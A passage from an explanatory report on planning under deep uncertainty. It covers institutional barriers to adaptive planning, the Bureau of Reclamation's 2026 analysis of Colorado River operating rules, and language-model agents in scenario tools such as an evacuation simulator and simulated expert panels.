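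Kruitwagen describes a similar preference in real organisations for reducing an investment decision to a single expected value. British water companies, for example, have a legal duty to produce long-term plans. They model uncertainty about the weather, technology and their customers' behaviour at length, then use the results to define one optimal investment strategy. They are able to study uncertainty, but regulation drives much of what they decide, so a robust plan that costs more under the central forecast needs a justification the regulator will accept.

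One solution is to translate the results into a form the organisation already uses. Schwarz told the California seminar that the Department of Water Resources planned to give decision makers a few scenarios for the State Water Project, each with a probability-based "level of concern". This level shows how extreme a scenario is compared with the others. But it relies on probabilities, which DMDU analysts try to postpone using, so the approach works only if people can broadly agree on them.

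Adaptive plans can also conflict with the law, as they did when US judges rejected water plans that did not specify how agencies would meet their duties. An agency can reduce that risk by binding itself to each trigger and the action that follows, but it then has less freedom to respond differently if a trigger proves to be poor.

### Time, money and outside experts

Lempert told the seminar that the extra modelling and consultation may not be worthwhile for a small project. Large projects that already have suitable models can add a stress test more easily. Los Angeles, for example, had used computer models to choose measures against water pollution in the Tujunga Wash, the largest sub-basin of the Los Angeles River. Lempert's team used the same models to test the plan in more than 100 futures with different patterns of land use and rainfall, then reduced the results to two scenarios that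 officials could discuss.

Computing time can also be a problem. Schlumberger and colleagues note that some analyses need hundreds of thousands of runs. If each run takes an hour, 100,000 runs would take a single processor more than 11 years. A thousand processors could finish in about four days, but somebody has to know how to divide the work among them, and the Python tools can be too slow for the largest studies.

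A town can start smaller, with a pathways workshop. Andrew Warren of Deltares said at the seminars that this typically takes less than a day and that many groups need no further analysis. Cost is therefore a good reason for a small town to avoid a full RDM study, but it doesn't justify failing to ask under what conditions the town's plan would fail. An agency can also run a short stress test after choosing a plan, but by then officials may be unwilling to reconsider it.

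Analysts usually apply the methods on behalf of decision makers because they require so much skill and time, according to Bonjean Stanton and Roelich. In Los Angeles, for example, RAND researchers carried out the test of the city's plan. When outside experts leave, the organisation may keep the report but lose the ability to repeat the work. This matters most for adaptive plans. If the town's builders fall behind in the sixth year, somebody has to update the model and check whether the trigger still makes sense, but the consultant's contract may have ended long before then.

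The Department of Water Resources avoided some of this dependence by having its own staff use stress tests, decision scaling and RDM, but few towns could employ such specialists. Warren added that agencies often need a "change agent", an employee who sees the value of a method and persuades others to try it. That person can be fairly junior if they have good connections. But relying on one enthusiast is risky, because the effort can end if that person changes jobs or the agency reorganises.

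### Officials who admit they do not know

A stress test can embarrass the people who commission it. The Los Angeles analysis separated futures in which the plan met its water-quality goals from those in which it missed them. Lempert found the result a powerful tool in policy discussions, but an opponent of the plan could also use it by quoting only the failures. Publishing a single forecast gives critics less material, at least until the forecast turns out to be wrong.

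Kruitwagen points out that organisations plan for decades, while the people responsible may hold their posts for only a few years. An official who admits uncertainty today takes the criticism, and the benefit of a better plan may go to a successor. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich add that infrastructure decisions are so visible that officials can't risk being seen making a wrong one. Fear of a mistake can delay a decision or make officials unwilling to try a method that nobody has used on their system before.

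Politics also makes it harder to keep options open. Lempert said that some groups oppose adaptive strategies because they have enough influence to lock in what they want now and may lose that influence later. Residents along the Hutt River had a similar reason for wanting an early decision. Reserving money for the later steps might change this, but explaining the method more clearly will not.

The Dutch Delta Programme has a dedicated fund and a law behind it, but slides from the Dutch infrastructure ministry (IenW, 2022) still list losing political support, priority or funding as an uncertainty, alongside climate change and population. The ministry also relies on a commissioner and annual progress reports to keep the programme going. Bloemen and colleagues recommend designing a long-term programme to keep politicians "at arm's length" once they have decided to start it. Planners then need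 to explain, in terms that suit the politics of the moment, how they are dealing with uncertainty. Later they need a monitoring system whose results feed directly into decisions.

Keeping politicians at a distance protects analysts from pressure to drop awkward scenarios, but it can also exclude the people who must eventually pay for the plan from making it. Dutch experience does not show that the arrangement has solved this problem. *Between adaptability and the urge to control*, which examines the national approach and its use in the Rotterdam region, finds policymakers torn between staying adaptable and keeping control. According to *Governance of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands (2021)*, a master's-level study written ten years after the programme adopted the approach, little was known about how the approach worked in practice.

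### Options that politics has ruled out

Comparing plans for robustness is useful only if more than one of them could be carried out. Suppose the town's council has promised never to send children to neighbouring towns and has already sold the spare land. Those decisions rule out plans B and C, and no ranking rule can change the outcome. An analyst who doesn't know about the promise may work for months to show that plan B has the best worst case.

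None of the cases that Bonjean Stanton and Roelich reviewed considered how an organisation's objectives and culture might rule out options. Some studies may therefore have recommended plans that the organisation could never adopt. The researchers also report that only about 3% of the documents treated policy as uncertain. This is a strange omission for studies of decisions that last decades, because a future government may refuse to fund the next step of a plan or allow something that is forbidden today.

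What is politically acceptable can also change during an analysis. Franks Tract is a flooded island of about 3,000 acres in the Delta, which people use for fishing and recreation. When Brett Milligan of the University of California, Davis, and others first surveyed local residents about redesigning it, most wanted no changes. The designers worked through several rounds of scenarios with residents and state agencies, revising the designs in response to comments. At the end, most participants chose a design that changed the tract significantly.

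An analyst who had treated the first survey as a fixed constraint would have dropped that design. The people who stayed until the end may have been more open to change than the residents who answered the first survey, so the process may have changed fewer minds than the two results suggest. Still, the case gives analysts a reason to find out why people reject an option before removing it. If the council opposes sending children elsewhere because of the long bus journey, a faster route might bring plan B back into consideration. An objection based on a public promise made before an election would be much harder to overcome.

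### Influence that leaves no trace

Defenders of the tools reply that counting adopted plans misses most of the tools' influence. People may leave a workshop with a better understanding of a danger and use it in a decision years later without mentioning the workshop. Warren told the seminar that one of the greatest benefits of pathways is that they make people think broadly about future problems. The Dutch map-table users also valued better conversations.

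Researchers would find some of this influence hard to see. Kruitwagen notes that company boards may rarely turn down an investment proposal, which raises the question of whether their analysts really make the decisions. If so, an analyst could run a stress test, drop a weak plan and send the board a better one. The board's papers would contain a single recommendation without the method behind it, so a search of published documents for "deep uncertainties" would miss the stress test.

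In 2011, the US Geological Survey published ARkStorm, a scenario in which a series of storms like those of 1861–62 hits California. It covered floods, landslides, damage to buildings and the economic effects. Wallace and colleagues say that participating agencies reported using the results to improve their preparations. A count of computer studies would miss this effect. However, the agencies were reporting on their own improvements, and some might have made the same changes after an ordinary flood review. ARkStorm was also a single detailed scenario, so its success is stronger evidence for imagining extreme events than for running a model thousands of times.

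The Delta documents suggest that such influence has limits. ARkStorm came out five years before the earliest of the 18 documents and dealt with the kind of extreme event that the board wanted planners to consider. Yet only five documents contained a worst case, and the board found deep uncertainty in none of them. Awareness may have improved emergency preparations without affecting long-term plans. Or it may have affected those plans in ways that the written scenarios don't show. The board's interviews could have picked up that effect only if people remembered and mentioned it.

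The reply is therefore plausible, but if any conversation counts as influence, no result could show that a tool had failed. Researchers could make the claim testable by writing down in advance what they expect an exercise to change, such as the range of futures in the next draft or the number of options the council considers. They could then compare drafts from before and after the exercise with those of similar agencies that did not take part.

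The California seminars could be studied in a similar way. Between 35 and 80 people watched each one live, including staff from state and local agencies. The 18 documents the board reviewed date from before the series or from its first year, so the board could repeat its review with later plans and compare agencies whose staff attended with those whose staff didn't. Agencies that chose to attend may already have been more interested in uncertainty, so researchers would also need to compare each agency's new plans with its old ones.

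## The Colorado River: deep-uncertainty analysis in a contested decision

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people and nearly 5.5 million acres of farmland in seven US states and Mexico. The federal Bureau of Reclamation runs the dams that hold the river's two largest reservoirs, Lake Powell and, downstream, Lake Mead. The rules for operating them in dry years date from 2007 and expire in 2026. The Bureau used DMDU methods to compare possible replacements while the states argued over who should give up water.

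The argument goes back to a 1922 compact that granted each half of the basin 7.5 million acre-feet a year. (An acre-foot, about 1.2 million litres, covers an acre one foot deep.) The compact was based on an average flow of 18 million acre-feet, according to The Fence Post's *Feds plot new plan for the Colorado River’s next 10 years*. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts the average for the last seven years at 10.3 million. The Lower Basin states (Arizona, California and Nevada) wanted mandatory cuts across the whole basin. The Upper Basin states (Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming) replied that their users already go short whenever the mountains get little snow.

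### From risk percentages to 1,200 futures

The Bureau of Reclamation began using DMDU methods in a 2012 study of the basin's water supply and demand, working with RAND. It later paid for more research, including Bonham and colleagues' comparison of robustness rules. *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (2026), the Bureau's final environmental impact statement on the new rules, explains why it uses these methods. Research since 2004 had improved predictions of the river only slightly. The risk percentages in earlier plans had also failed to convey the real danger, which left the reservoirs with too little protection against drought. Such percentages, like the share of failures in a stress test, depend on which futures the analysts choose to run.

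The Bureau of Reclamation published a draft of the impact statement in January 2026. It compared four new plans with a "no action" option, which would roughly restore pre-2007 practice. According to the Bureau's *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), an appendix to the draft, analysts combined 400 sequences of river flow, some drier than anything on record, with three starting levels of storage to make 1,200 futures running from 2027 to 2060. They ran every plan through all 1,200 futures in the Bureau's main river model and used other models for effects on hydropower, water temperature, smallmouth bass and dust.

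A plan's robustness was the share of futures in which it met a stated goal. One goal was to keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month. Below 3,490 feet, the dam cannot generate electricity, and water can leave only through outlets that engineers do not trust for long continuous use. The goal leaves a ten-foot margin, but a single month below 3,500 feet counts as failure.

The draft contains more than 100 robustness and failure analyses covering 17 subjects, from water deliveries to fish. The Bureau's staff could set the goals for water themselves but needed outside specialists for many of the other subjects. Each subject took three to six meetings.

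### One flow statistic at a time

The analysts then used PRIM, the box-finding algorithm, to find the river conditions in which each plan fails. PRIM can combine several factors, but they gave it one flow statistic at a time to keep the results readable. They tried 15 statistics, such as the driest single year and the average of the driest ten years. For each one, they set the cut-off so that about 90% of the futures predicted to meet the goal did meet it. They kept the statistic that best predicted failure on average across the plans.

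One of the plans, Supply Driven, sets Lake Powell's yearly release at 65% of the river's average natural flow over the previous three years. The analysts found that the lake is likely to fall below 3,500 feet under this plan if the river's flow averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year during a ten-year drought. The flow averaged 11.8 million in the worst ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, so the plan would probably fail if that drought were repeated.

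People can use this result without agreeing on any probability. A negotiator who likes the plan has to explain why the next three decades will not include another ten years like those.

Reducing the result to one threshold loses information. The threshold and the worst recorded average differ by less than 1%, so the comparison shows that the plan has almost no margin, not that it would certainly fail. The plan also fails in about one in ten of the futures that the threshold classifies as safe. A ten-year average ignores the order of the years, but several very dry years in a row may empty a reservoir that could survive the same years spread out. Because the analysts looked for thresholds only in the flow, each threshold combines results from the three starting lake levels. A plan that starts with a nearly empty lake will probably fail even at some flows above the threshold.

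The reservoirs' starting levels turned out to matter. *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water* (Gardner, 2026) reports that Lake Mead fell to its lowest recorded level on 7 August 2026 and that Lake Powell reached a record low about a week later.

### A website for designing rules

The Bureau of Reclamation wanted the states, tribes and other interested groups to understand these methods before they had to respond to the results. It gave six training webinars between May and November 2023, then launched a public website where people could design and test their own rules. The Bureau's *Post-2026 Operations Exploration Web Tool* describes how users choose among up to 48 combinations of ways to set Lake Powell's releases and the Lower Basin's deliveries, adjust the details and state what they want the plan to achieve. The site runs the plan through the Bureau's own river model, using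 more than 8,000 combinations of river flow, demand and starting storage, and reports how robust the plan is and when it fails.

The site requires no coding, unlike most of the tools in Schlumberger and colleagues' list, and users can ask the Bureau's staff to model rules that the menus do not offer. By November 2025, 791 people had registered and users had created 356 strategies, so at least 435 users (55%) had created none. They may still have learned something by comparing the hundreds of strategies the Bureau had preloaded. The Bureau assumes that many people gained valuable knowledge, but the appendix reports no test of what they learned.

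The Bureau of Reclamation says its own site did much to shape the shortage and release rules in one of the draft's plans, Maximum Operational Flexibility, which drew on a proposal from conservation groups. The Bureau also credits the site with helping it, the National Park Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service agree on goals that shaped another plan, Enhanced Coordination.

The site hides who designed each strategy, even from the Bureau, so a state's staff could test a concession without weakening its position in the talks. But no one can tell from the site's records whether any of the states' negotiators used it. *Years of Colorado River talks failed to produce a deal* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the states bargained behind closed doors.

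Outside groups did argue from the Bureau's results. Audubon's *Conservation Groups’ Joint Comment Letter* (2026) urges the Bureau to assemble a final plan from the elements "that the analysis shows actually work" instead of picking one of the draft's plans. Conservationists had reason to like the results, though, because the plan based on a conservation proposal did very well.

The Colorado River District, a public agency in western Colorado, objects in its *Comments regarding Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies* (2026) that several plans rely on people upstream of Lake Powell to save water, although the draft does not examine how saving it would affect them. The Bureau answers in the final statement that nobody yet knows how those people would save water, and that any later federal decisions about it will get their own review. This answer is reasonable under environmental law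 but weak for comparing plans, because a plan's robustness score includes the benefit of the water saved upstream, while the analysis leaves out the losses to the farms and towns that save it.

### The plan the government chose

The draft did not name a preferred plan because the Bureau hoped the states would still agree on one. The draft received 18,127 comments, mostly form letters, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Colorado River Post-2026 Operations*. The Secretary of the Interior met the seven governors several times, without success. Myskow (2026) reports in *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* that the Bureau announced in June that it would impose a ten-year plan if the states could not agree. The Bureau added its preferred plan to the final statement, published on 31 July.

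The final statement uses 400 futures and focuses on the next ten to thirteen years. The table shows water volumes in millions of acre-feet a year, and the cuts include assumed reductions for Mexico.

| Plan | Largest Lower Basin cut | Futures with Powell always above 3,500 feet | Futures with Mead always above 975 feet | Ten-year average flow at or below which Powell probably falls under 3,500 feet |
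|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.6 | 4% | 32% | 19.6 |
| Basic Coordination | 1.48 | 19% | 62% | 11.9 |
| Supply Driven | 2.1 | 35% | 69% or 81% | 12.5 |
| Preferred plan | 3.6 | 58% | 72% | 10.1 |
| Enhanced Coordination | 3.0 | 81% | 74% | 9.3 |
| Maximum Operational Flexibility | 4.0 | 94% | 77% | 8.1 |

The two plans that the Bureau associates with its website protect Lake Powell best. This is partly to be expected, because people could use the site to adjust their ideas until they did well in the same river model. The government chose neither plan. Its own plan protects Lake Powell in fewer futures, but its cuts are smaller on average than those in other plans that protect the reservoirs about as well in a repeat of the worst recorded drought. No plan does well if the river shrinks much further. When the flow averages less than 10 million acre-feet, even the three most protective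 plans leave Lake Mead below 975 feet in about half the months or more.

The threshold for Supply Driven is higher in the final statement than in the draft because the final statement uses the average for 2027 to 2036, while the draft used the driest ten years at any time up to 2060. A lower threshold does not always mean a safer plan. Basic Coordination has a lower threshold than Supply Driven but keeps Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in only 19% of futures, compared with 35% for Supply Driven. The thresholds cover ten years and the percentages cover thirteen, which may explain part of this mismatch.

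The Bureau of Reclamation calls its preferred plan "reasonably unlikely to be vulnerable" in the next ten years, because the river has never averaged as little as 10.1 million acre-feet over a decade. This judgment treats the past as a guide to what is likely, which is the kind of reasoning the method was supposed to replace. Recent flows also leave little margin. If the next ten years match the last seven, the flow will be only 0.2 million acre-feet above the plan's threshold. The Bureau does warn that 2017 to 2026 will probably be the driest decade on record, at about 11.5 million acre-feet.

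### A framework with few fixed rules

The government adopted the plan on 21 August 2026 in the Department of the Interior's *Decision Framework for Colorado River Guidelines* (2026). The plan sets limits for 2027 to 2036, and the Department expects to issue detailed rules within them every two years. The Department may cut the Lower Basin states' supply by up to 3.0 million acre-feet a year, 40% of their normal 7.5 million, and may release 5 to 12 million acre-feet a year from Lake Powell. If the states reach an agreement, the Department will give it priority in the next set of rules.

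This resembles an adaptive plan, but most of it lacks the prepared actions that make a trigger useful. If forecasts put Lake Powell below 3,500 feet, officials will consult on what else to do. They have some measures ready, such as releasing water from upstream reservoirs, but the decision does not set how much water each state would lose at each lake level.

The Department left this open on purpose so that it could respond to changes in the river and leave room for a deal, but that makes it harder for people to plan ahead. One of the Bureau's aims was to make yearly supplies more predictable, and it originally intended the new rules to last about 20 years. An Arizona city deciding whether to build a recycling plant now has detailed rules for only two years.

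### Cuts, lawsuits and stalled deals

The rules for 2027 and 2028 require cuts from Arizona, California and Nevada but not from Colorado (Thakore, 2026, *Colorado is spared from mandatory cuts as feds finalize Colorado River rules*). Arizona's cut rises by 48% to 760,000 acre-feet a year, about 27% of its supply (ABC15, 2026, *Arizona's Colorado River water cuts to increase by 48%*).

Nevada had sued the federal government by 25 August (Klepp, 2026, *Arizona water leaders 'assessing' Nevada lawsuit*). Arizona's water department asked to join the case on 16 October (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). The department argues that the cuts would devastate the state's economy (Myskow, 2026, *Arizona Joins Lawsuit Challenging the Federal Government’s Plan for the Colorado River*). In early November the federal government asked for more time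 to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

Some water users liked the plan better. The Colorado River Indian Tribes welcomed its protection of existing priority rights, which give water first to the holders of older rights. Their chairwoman, Amelia Flores, still asked for more meaningful consultation, according to the journalist Charles Wallace.

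Talks continued in smaller groups. Lower Basin negotiators worked on a deal to ease Arizona's cuts, but it stalled in November because water agencies in California could not agree how to share their part of the savings (Hager, 2026, *This Colorado River plan would ease Arizona water cutbacks*). In the Upper Basin, voluntary conservation programmes moved ahead, but the four states and the federal government had not settled how to credit and store the water saved (Bolster, 2026, *Conservation Programs in the Colorado River’s Upper Basin Inch Forward*).

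These failures matter because past deals have worked. In a letter to readers of the final statement, the Bureau of Reclamation (2026) credits earlier agreements with keeping Lake Mead about 150 feet higher than it would otherwise be. The Colorado River Research Group, whose members are mostly university researchers, concludes that the basin's system of governance "has collapsed" and that judges will now make decisions that the states used to negotiate.

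### What the analysis changed

The analysis affected which plans the government considered. The Bureau gave outsiders the same river model its own analysts used, and at least two of the plans it studied in detail came partly from work on the website. It also tested every plan against droughts worse than any on record.

The DMDU analysis's effect on the final choice is harder to see. In the section explaining its decision, the Department lists 26 years of drought, record-low storage, the weakness of the 2007 rules, and the states' failure to agree before new operations had to begin on 1 October. Those facts would have supported a flexible, short-term plan whatever method the analysts had used. The Department describes the DMDU analysis in a later section, on environmental review.

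But the Department also relies on the final statement's conclusion, drawn from the DMDU results, that the plan strikes an appropriate balance between protecting the dams and supplying water users. The analysis therefore helped justify the decision, though the documents do not show that the analysis led to it. Even the limit of 3.0 million acre-feet on cuts could have come from a federal wildlife review, which had already approved reductions of up to that amount in the river's flow below Lake Mead through January 2028.

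A stronger claim is that the analysis kept the states from arguing over a forecast. If the Bureau had relied on a single forecast, each side could have attacked it, as Lempert and colleagues warned. In public, Nevada and Arizona have complained mainly about the harm the cuts would do. That is consistent with the claim, but the losses are so large that the states might have fought over the cuts anyway.

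### Who bears the loss

The Bureau's appendix defines deep uncertainty as a lack of scientific agreement about how likely different river flows are. Lempert and colleagues' definition, which the appendix cites, also covers cases where people cannot agree how to value the outcomes. The 400 flow sequences address the uncertainty about flows, but the states disagree mostly about how to value the outcomes.

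Suppose users have to cut their water use by a million acre-feet in a dry year. Arizona could make the whole cut, or the seven states could share it. If both arrangements keep Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in the same fraction of futures, they have the same robustness score. The score is therefore no reason for Arizona to accept the first arrangement or for Colorado to accept the second.

The way the states share a cut can also affect the reservoirs. The Bureau modelled two versions of Supply Driven with the same maximum cut. Lake Mead stays above 975 feet in 69% of futures under the version that gives more weight to older rights, and in 81% under the version that spreads cuts in proportion. The Bureau attributes the difference to how each version interacts with assumptions about the water that users save and store in the lake. Negotiators could use that information, but under proportional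 cuts, people with older rights would still give up something valuable for a benefit that everyone shares.

The Bureau also modelled how shortages would fall on different users, so the parties could see what they would lose under each plan. Defenders of the analysis can cite this, but seeing the trade-offs helps most when people have not yet decided what they want. The states had a century of legal claims behind them, and a clear estimate of a state's losses may have strengthened its legal case rather than made its negotiators more flexible.

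The analysis also left out uncertainty about what would happen without a deal, which probably mattered a lot in the talks. A state deciding whether to accept a deal compares it with what it expects to get otherwise. For Colorado, that turned out to be two years with no mandatory cuts, while for Arizona and Nevada it depends partly on what a judge decides. Each of the draft's 1,200 futures combined a flow sequence with a starting storage level, so none included a court ruling. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich found that infrastructure studies in general rarely treat policy as uncertain. Analysts could have tested each proposed deal against several possible rulings, but government lawyers would probably have objected to publishing the ways their side might lose in court.

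## Language models in scenario tools

The Colorado River analysts simulated the river in detail but left out how states, farmers and courts would react to new rules. Agent-based models are one way to include such reactions. An analyst simulates many people or organisations, gives each one rules for responding to its surroundings, and runs the model to see the combined effect of their choices. For the town's school, the analyst might simulate 3,000 families, let each one move if it finds a better school place nearby, and see which neighbourhoods fill up.

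Researchers have recently begun to replace those fixed rules with a large language model, the type of software behind ChatGPT. The resulting language-model agents are simulated people whose choices and stated reasons come from the model. Others have used language models to draft the equations for a stress test or to play a panel of experts.

### Why policy simulators stayed with analysts

Lempert discussed agent-based models as policy simulators in a two-page article in 2002. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) cites it for the view that simulations can help officials examine assumptions and find blind spots, not just rank policies by predicted results.

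Agent-based models have worked well for the physical movement of crowds. In one from 1995, walkers move as if forces pulled them towards their goal and pushed them away from walls and from one another. Such a model can show where a crowd will jam, but its walkers don't misread a text message or turn back to look for a grandmother. An analyst can add a rule for each such behaviour, but somebody has to think of it and choose its numbers, which often strongly affect the results. Most of these simulations also run from start to finish and then report totals, so a planner can't step in halfway or ask why one group went the wrong way.

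The university emergency planners in Li and colleagues' study knew about such models but had never used them, because they doubted the models could capture the details of their work. They relied on meetings, the previous year's plan and tabletop exercises, though they had complaints about these too. One said that a tabletop exercise deals with "a kind of blank human", so everyone in it implicitly behaves the same way.

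### Building a simulation with one planning team

The researchers worked with five of these planners from May 2024 to August 2025 and took the simulation through five rounds of design.

| Round | Simulated people | Subject | Planners' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Students discussing a lockdown announcement online | Doubted that anyone could check it |
| 2 | 500 | Students leaving a simplified stadium | Asked for aisles, volunteers, disabled people and realistic announcements |
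| 3 | 3,000 | Students and volunteers in the university's own stadium | Used recordings to train volunteers |
| 4 | Nearly 13,000 | The same stadium with families added | Agreed that it matched an ordinary exit |
| 5 | Nearly 13,000 | Changes to evacuation plans | Adopted two of three proposals |

The planners rejected the first version because rumours in a real emergency might spread through private chat groups that the university can't see. They and the researchers then chose the graduation ceremony, which takes place every year in a stadium where anyone can watch the crowd leave.

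Faults in the early versions led planners to raise points that had not come up when the researchers first asked what the simulation needed. One planner saw that all the simulated students moved at the same speed and asked whether people with disabilities would head for the exit with a ramp. Another pointed out that each graduate might bring at least two relatives and would want to find those relatives.

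The researchers found a more serious fault when they watched and filmed the real ceremony in May 2025. More than half of the people there were relatives or friends, and the worst congestion formed near their seats as students went to find them. The third version of the simulation had left these people out, yet the planners had already used recordings of it to train volunteers for that ceremony. The planners had started to trust the simulation once it showed their own stadium, before anyone had compared it with a real event.

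The fourth version added families, and the planners agreed that its exit time matched the roughly 20 minutes they had seen the real crowd take. They then used it to compare ways of speeding up an emergency evacuation, measuring the time until 80% of people were out. In a severe-weather scenario, opening an unused exit in the northwest corner cut this time by 23%, while moving the volunteers made little difference. One planner suggested a gate behind the stage, but it did worse than the northwest exit in the simulation, and the team dropped the idea.

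The planners adopted proposals to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones when a threat affects only part of the stadium, and to use different procedures for different emergencies. The new exit went to a formal feasibility review. Like other organisations, the team found it easiest to make changes within its own authority. Few studies of scenario tools can report such changes in practice. However, nobody has tested whether the changes make an evacuation safer, and the planners could check the simulation only against a crowd leaving on an ordinary day.

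### How WhatIf works

Li and colleagues drew four requirements for WhatIf from the same 16 months of work. Planners should be able to change a simulation easily while it runs, because they wanted to try a different wording as soon as they saw how people reacted to a warning. The tool should simulate thousands of people quickly enough to give results during a meeting. Several people should be able to work in it together, since different staff watch social media, manage procedures and follow events. Planners should also be able to examine one simulated person's reasons as well as totals for the crowd.

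The system simulates 12,278 people at the graduation ceremony, each with a short character description. If a planner changes the announcement, for example from "leave the stadium" to "leave by the north exits", the software sends the language model a description of each affected person's recent experience, the people and threats nearby, and the exits they can reach. For each person, the model returns a destination, a reason in plain words and sometimes a message to the person's family or friends. A group can take up to three rounds to discuss where to go. If the members don't agree, the software picks a destination from their earlier choices or sends them to the nearest exit.

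A fixed engine then moves everyone. It slows people in dense crowds, steers them around obstacles, and advances a fire or a gunman according to set rules. Each round represents two to three seconds and usually takes about one second to compute. The software calls the language model only when a person's situation changes, while everyone else keeps walking, because calling it for every person in every round would mean 1.8 million decisions in a standard run of 150 rounds.

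Users can add police, exits, obstacles or threats by clicking on the map, or they can type or speak a request. They can click on anyone in the crowd to read the reason for that person's actions, or ask them questions. They can branch, which means going back to an earlier moment, changing something and comparing what follows.

The engine contains many assumptions, which Li and colleagues list along with their sources. Some are their own estimates, such as the speed of police officers, for which they found no suitable public data, and the probability of a stampede, which they say is not a measured frequency. An RDM analyst would vary such numbers, but Li and colleagues leave that to future work. WhatIf therefore lets planners explore far fewer futures than scenario discovery does, but in much more detail.

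### Five planners and 259 changes

Li and colleagues tested WhatIf with five planners from one university team, three of whom had taken part in the earlier interviews. Each planner spent 30 minutes on a guided tornado exercise and 45 minutes developing a response to a gunman at the ceremony. Three of the five then worked on the gunman scenario together for 40 minutes.

Working alone on the gunman scenario, the planners created 14 simulations and made 259 changes, such as placing police or editing an announcement. Li and colleagues describe a cycle in which planners changed something, ran the simulation, inspected the results and branched to try again. This resembles the way experienced people test one action in one concrete case. But the evidence for the full cycle is thin, because only three planners branched, one of them only after a long period of inspecting and rerunning the simulation.

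The most important discovery came when a planner using WhatIf noticed that some disabled people were crossing the whole stadium, with a gunman present, to reach the only exit with a ramp. The team had not raised this problem in its tabletop exercises, and its discussion moved from evacuation routes to the design of the stadium. The discovery was not completely new, since a planner had asked about the ramp during the second design round and the researchers had added people with limited mobility in response. WhatIf showed the planners what having only one exit with a ramp could mean during a shooting, though planners with a stadium map and a good checklist might also have noticed the problem.

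When something looked wrong, the planners looked at individual cases before totals. One compared the totals to a final score, which shows that a team lost but not why. Li and colleagues also found that planners expected individual cases to persuade colleagues more than statistics would. But the planners inspected cases less often than this might suggest. The logs of the individual sessions record 32 inspections of simulated people and three interviews, compared with 259 changes. One planner said they sometimes forgot they could inspect people because WhatIf had so many features.

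Relying on cases can also mislead planners, because a striking case may be rare. Even if they never inspected the same person twice, the planners looked at only about 0.3% of a crowd of that size, and they picked people who caught their attention. Before changing a plan, planners should use the totals to check how many others acted the same way as the person they inspected.

In the group session, one planner worked the controls while the other two discussed what they saw, much as they would in an ordinary meeting. This session produced the fewest simulated deaths and the most efficient evacuation. All three planners had already practised alone, so the result does not show that working together helped. The death count also depends on the engine's assumptions and partly on chance, since the software uses random numbers for events such as whether a shot hits.

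The five planners' scores on a standard usability questionnaire ranged from 47 to 87 out of 100, and three of them rated their frustration at 5 or more out of 7. Li and colleagues say they can't separate the benefits of WhatIf from those of interactive simulation in general because they had no comparison group. To learn more, they could give two similar teams the same stadium and the same amount of time, one with WhatIf and the other with a map and a facilitator. Independent experts could then count the real weaknesses each team found.

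### Orderly crowds and similar answers

During the shooting, the simulated people gathered in orderly groups instead of scattering. One planner thought this was unrealistic, interviewed some of them, and found that they were waiting for their group to agree before moving. They did this at least partly because a rule in the software made groups discuss a destination first.

Another planner noticed that different simulated people gave very similar answers. If 12,000 simulated people react like a few dozen, a plan that works for the typical person will look safer than it is. Li and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the crowd behaves with enough variety, and that the shortcuts that keep WhatIf fast may make the problem worse under stress. They used gpt-4.1-nano, a small language model, and much stronger models have come out since. A newer model might produce more varied answers, but its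 agents would still wait for their group if the software required it.

WhatIf also left out parts of the real site, including underground tunnels and entrances that could serve as emergency exits. The planners knew about these, so they could allow for them. They would have had more trouble noticing a missing feature that their own plans also left out.

### Drafting models and playing experts

Language models can also help before any simulation starts. RDM and similar methods need a simulation model, and turning what residents say into equations takes a long time. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) propose a four-step procedure for producing a first draft of the model. The analyst gives the language model a plain description of the problem and asks it to identify the possible actions, uncertain factors, objectives and causal links. The analyst then asks how other groups might see the problem,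 has the language model combine everything into one specification, and asks for a Python program. People check and correct the result of each step before going on. The finished program can run in EMA Workbench.

Pei and colleagues tried this with ChatGPT 5.2 Instant on two hypothetical problems: how much pollution to release into a lake, and how a wind-power company should bid in an electricity market. Both times they got a working program with the expected parts after a few rounds of correction. The lake problem is a standard test case with published code, so a solution may have been in the language model's training data. The electricity problem is a better test because earlier studies had modelled it in different ways. But in both cases the researchers supplied descriptions that contained everything the model needed. Residents at a workshop leave things out and contradict one another, and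 sorting that out is much of the work.

In the town, an analyst could give a language model the resident's claim that families stay away because the town ignores newcomers, and soon have a simulation that includes reputation as a factor. This would help an analyst who might otherwise drop the idea for lack of time. But the language model would also set how fast a reputation changes and how strongly it affects families, and the resident probably couldn't check those assumptions in the Python code. The analyst could show the resident what happens in a few runs, then treat the strength of the effect as another uncertain factor.

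A language model can also take the experts' place. In Ross and Ross's German energy study, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview played five experts and filled in the cross-impact table. It was instructed to make the experts argue and not agree too quickly, then to record one agreed score for each effect and a confidence rating from 1 to 5. Other software varied the scores at random, with larger changes where confidence was low, and simulated 10,000 pathways from 2025 to 2050. The language model then played ten interest groups, which picked one pathway from a shortlist of four. It also played three modelling experts, who turned that pathway into numbers such as carbon prices. In the chosen pathway, Germany approaches net-zero emissions with little hydrogen and tightens its policies only in 2045.

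The procedure saves a lot of time, since human experts would need more than 31 hours to assign the 1,890 scores at one minute each. It also produced over 250,000 words of transcripts, so anyone can look up the argument recorded for a score, which few human panels allow.

The study does not show that the scores are right, because Ross and Ross did not compare them with human experts' scores. One language model played all five experts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent people. Ross and Ross mention that a different model could play each expert, though these models may have learned from much of the same text. The language model also produced the confidence ratings. If it gave a wrong score a high confidence rating, the random variation would probably be too small to reveal the error. The simulated interest groups had instructions to prefer pathways that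 reach net zero by 2050, so their choice is not evidence that real interest groups would support such a pathway.

It would be safer to run the simulated panel first, find which scores make the most difference, and ask human experts about those. The procedure already lets people step in at any stage.

### Generating stories by logic

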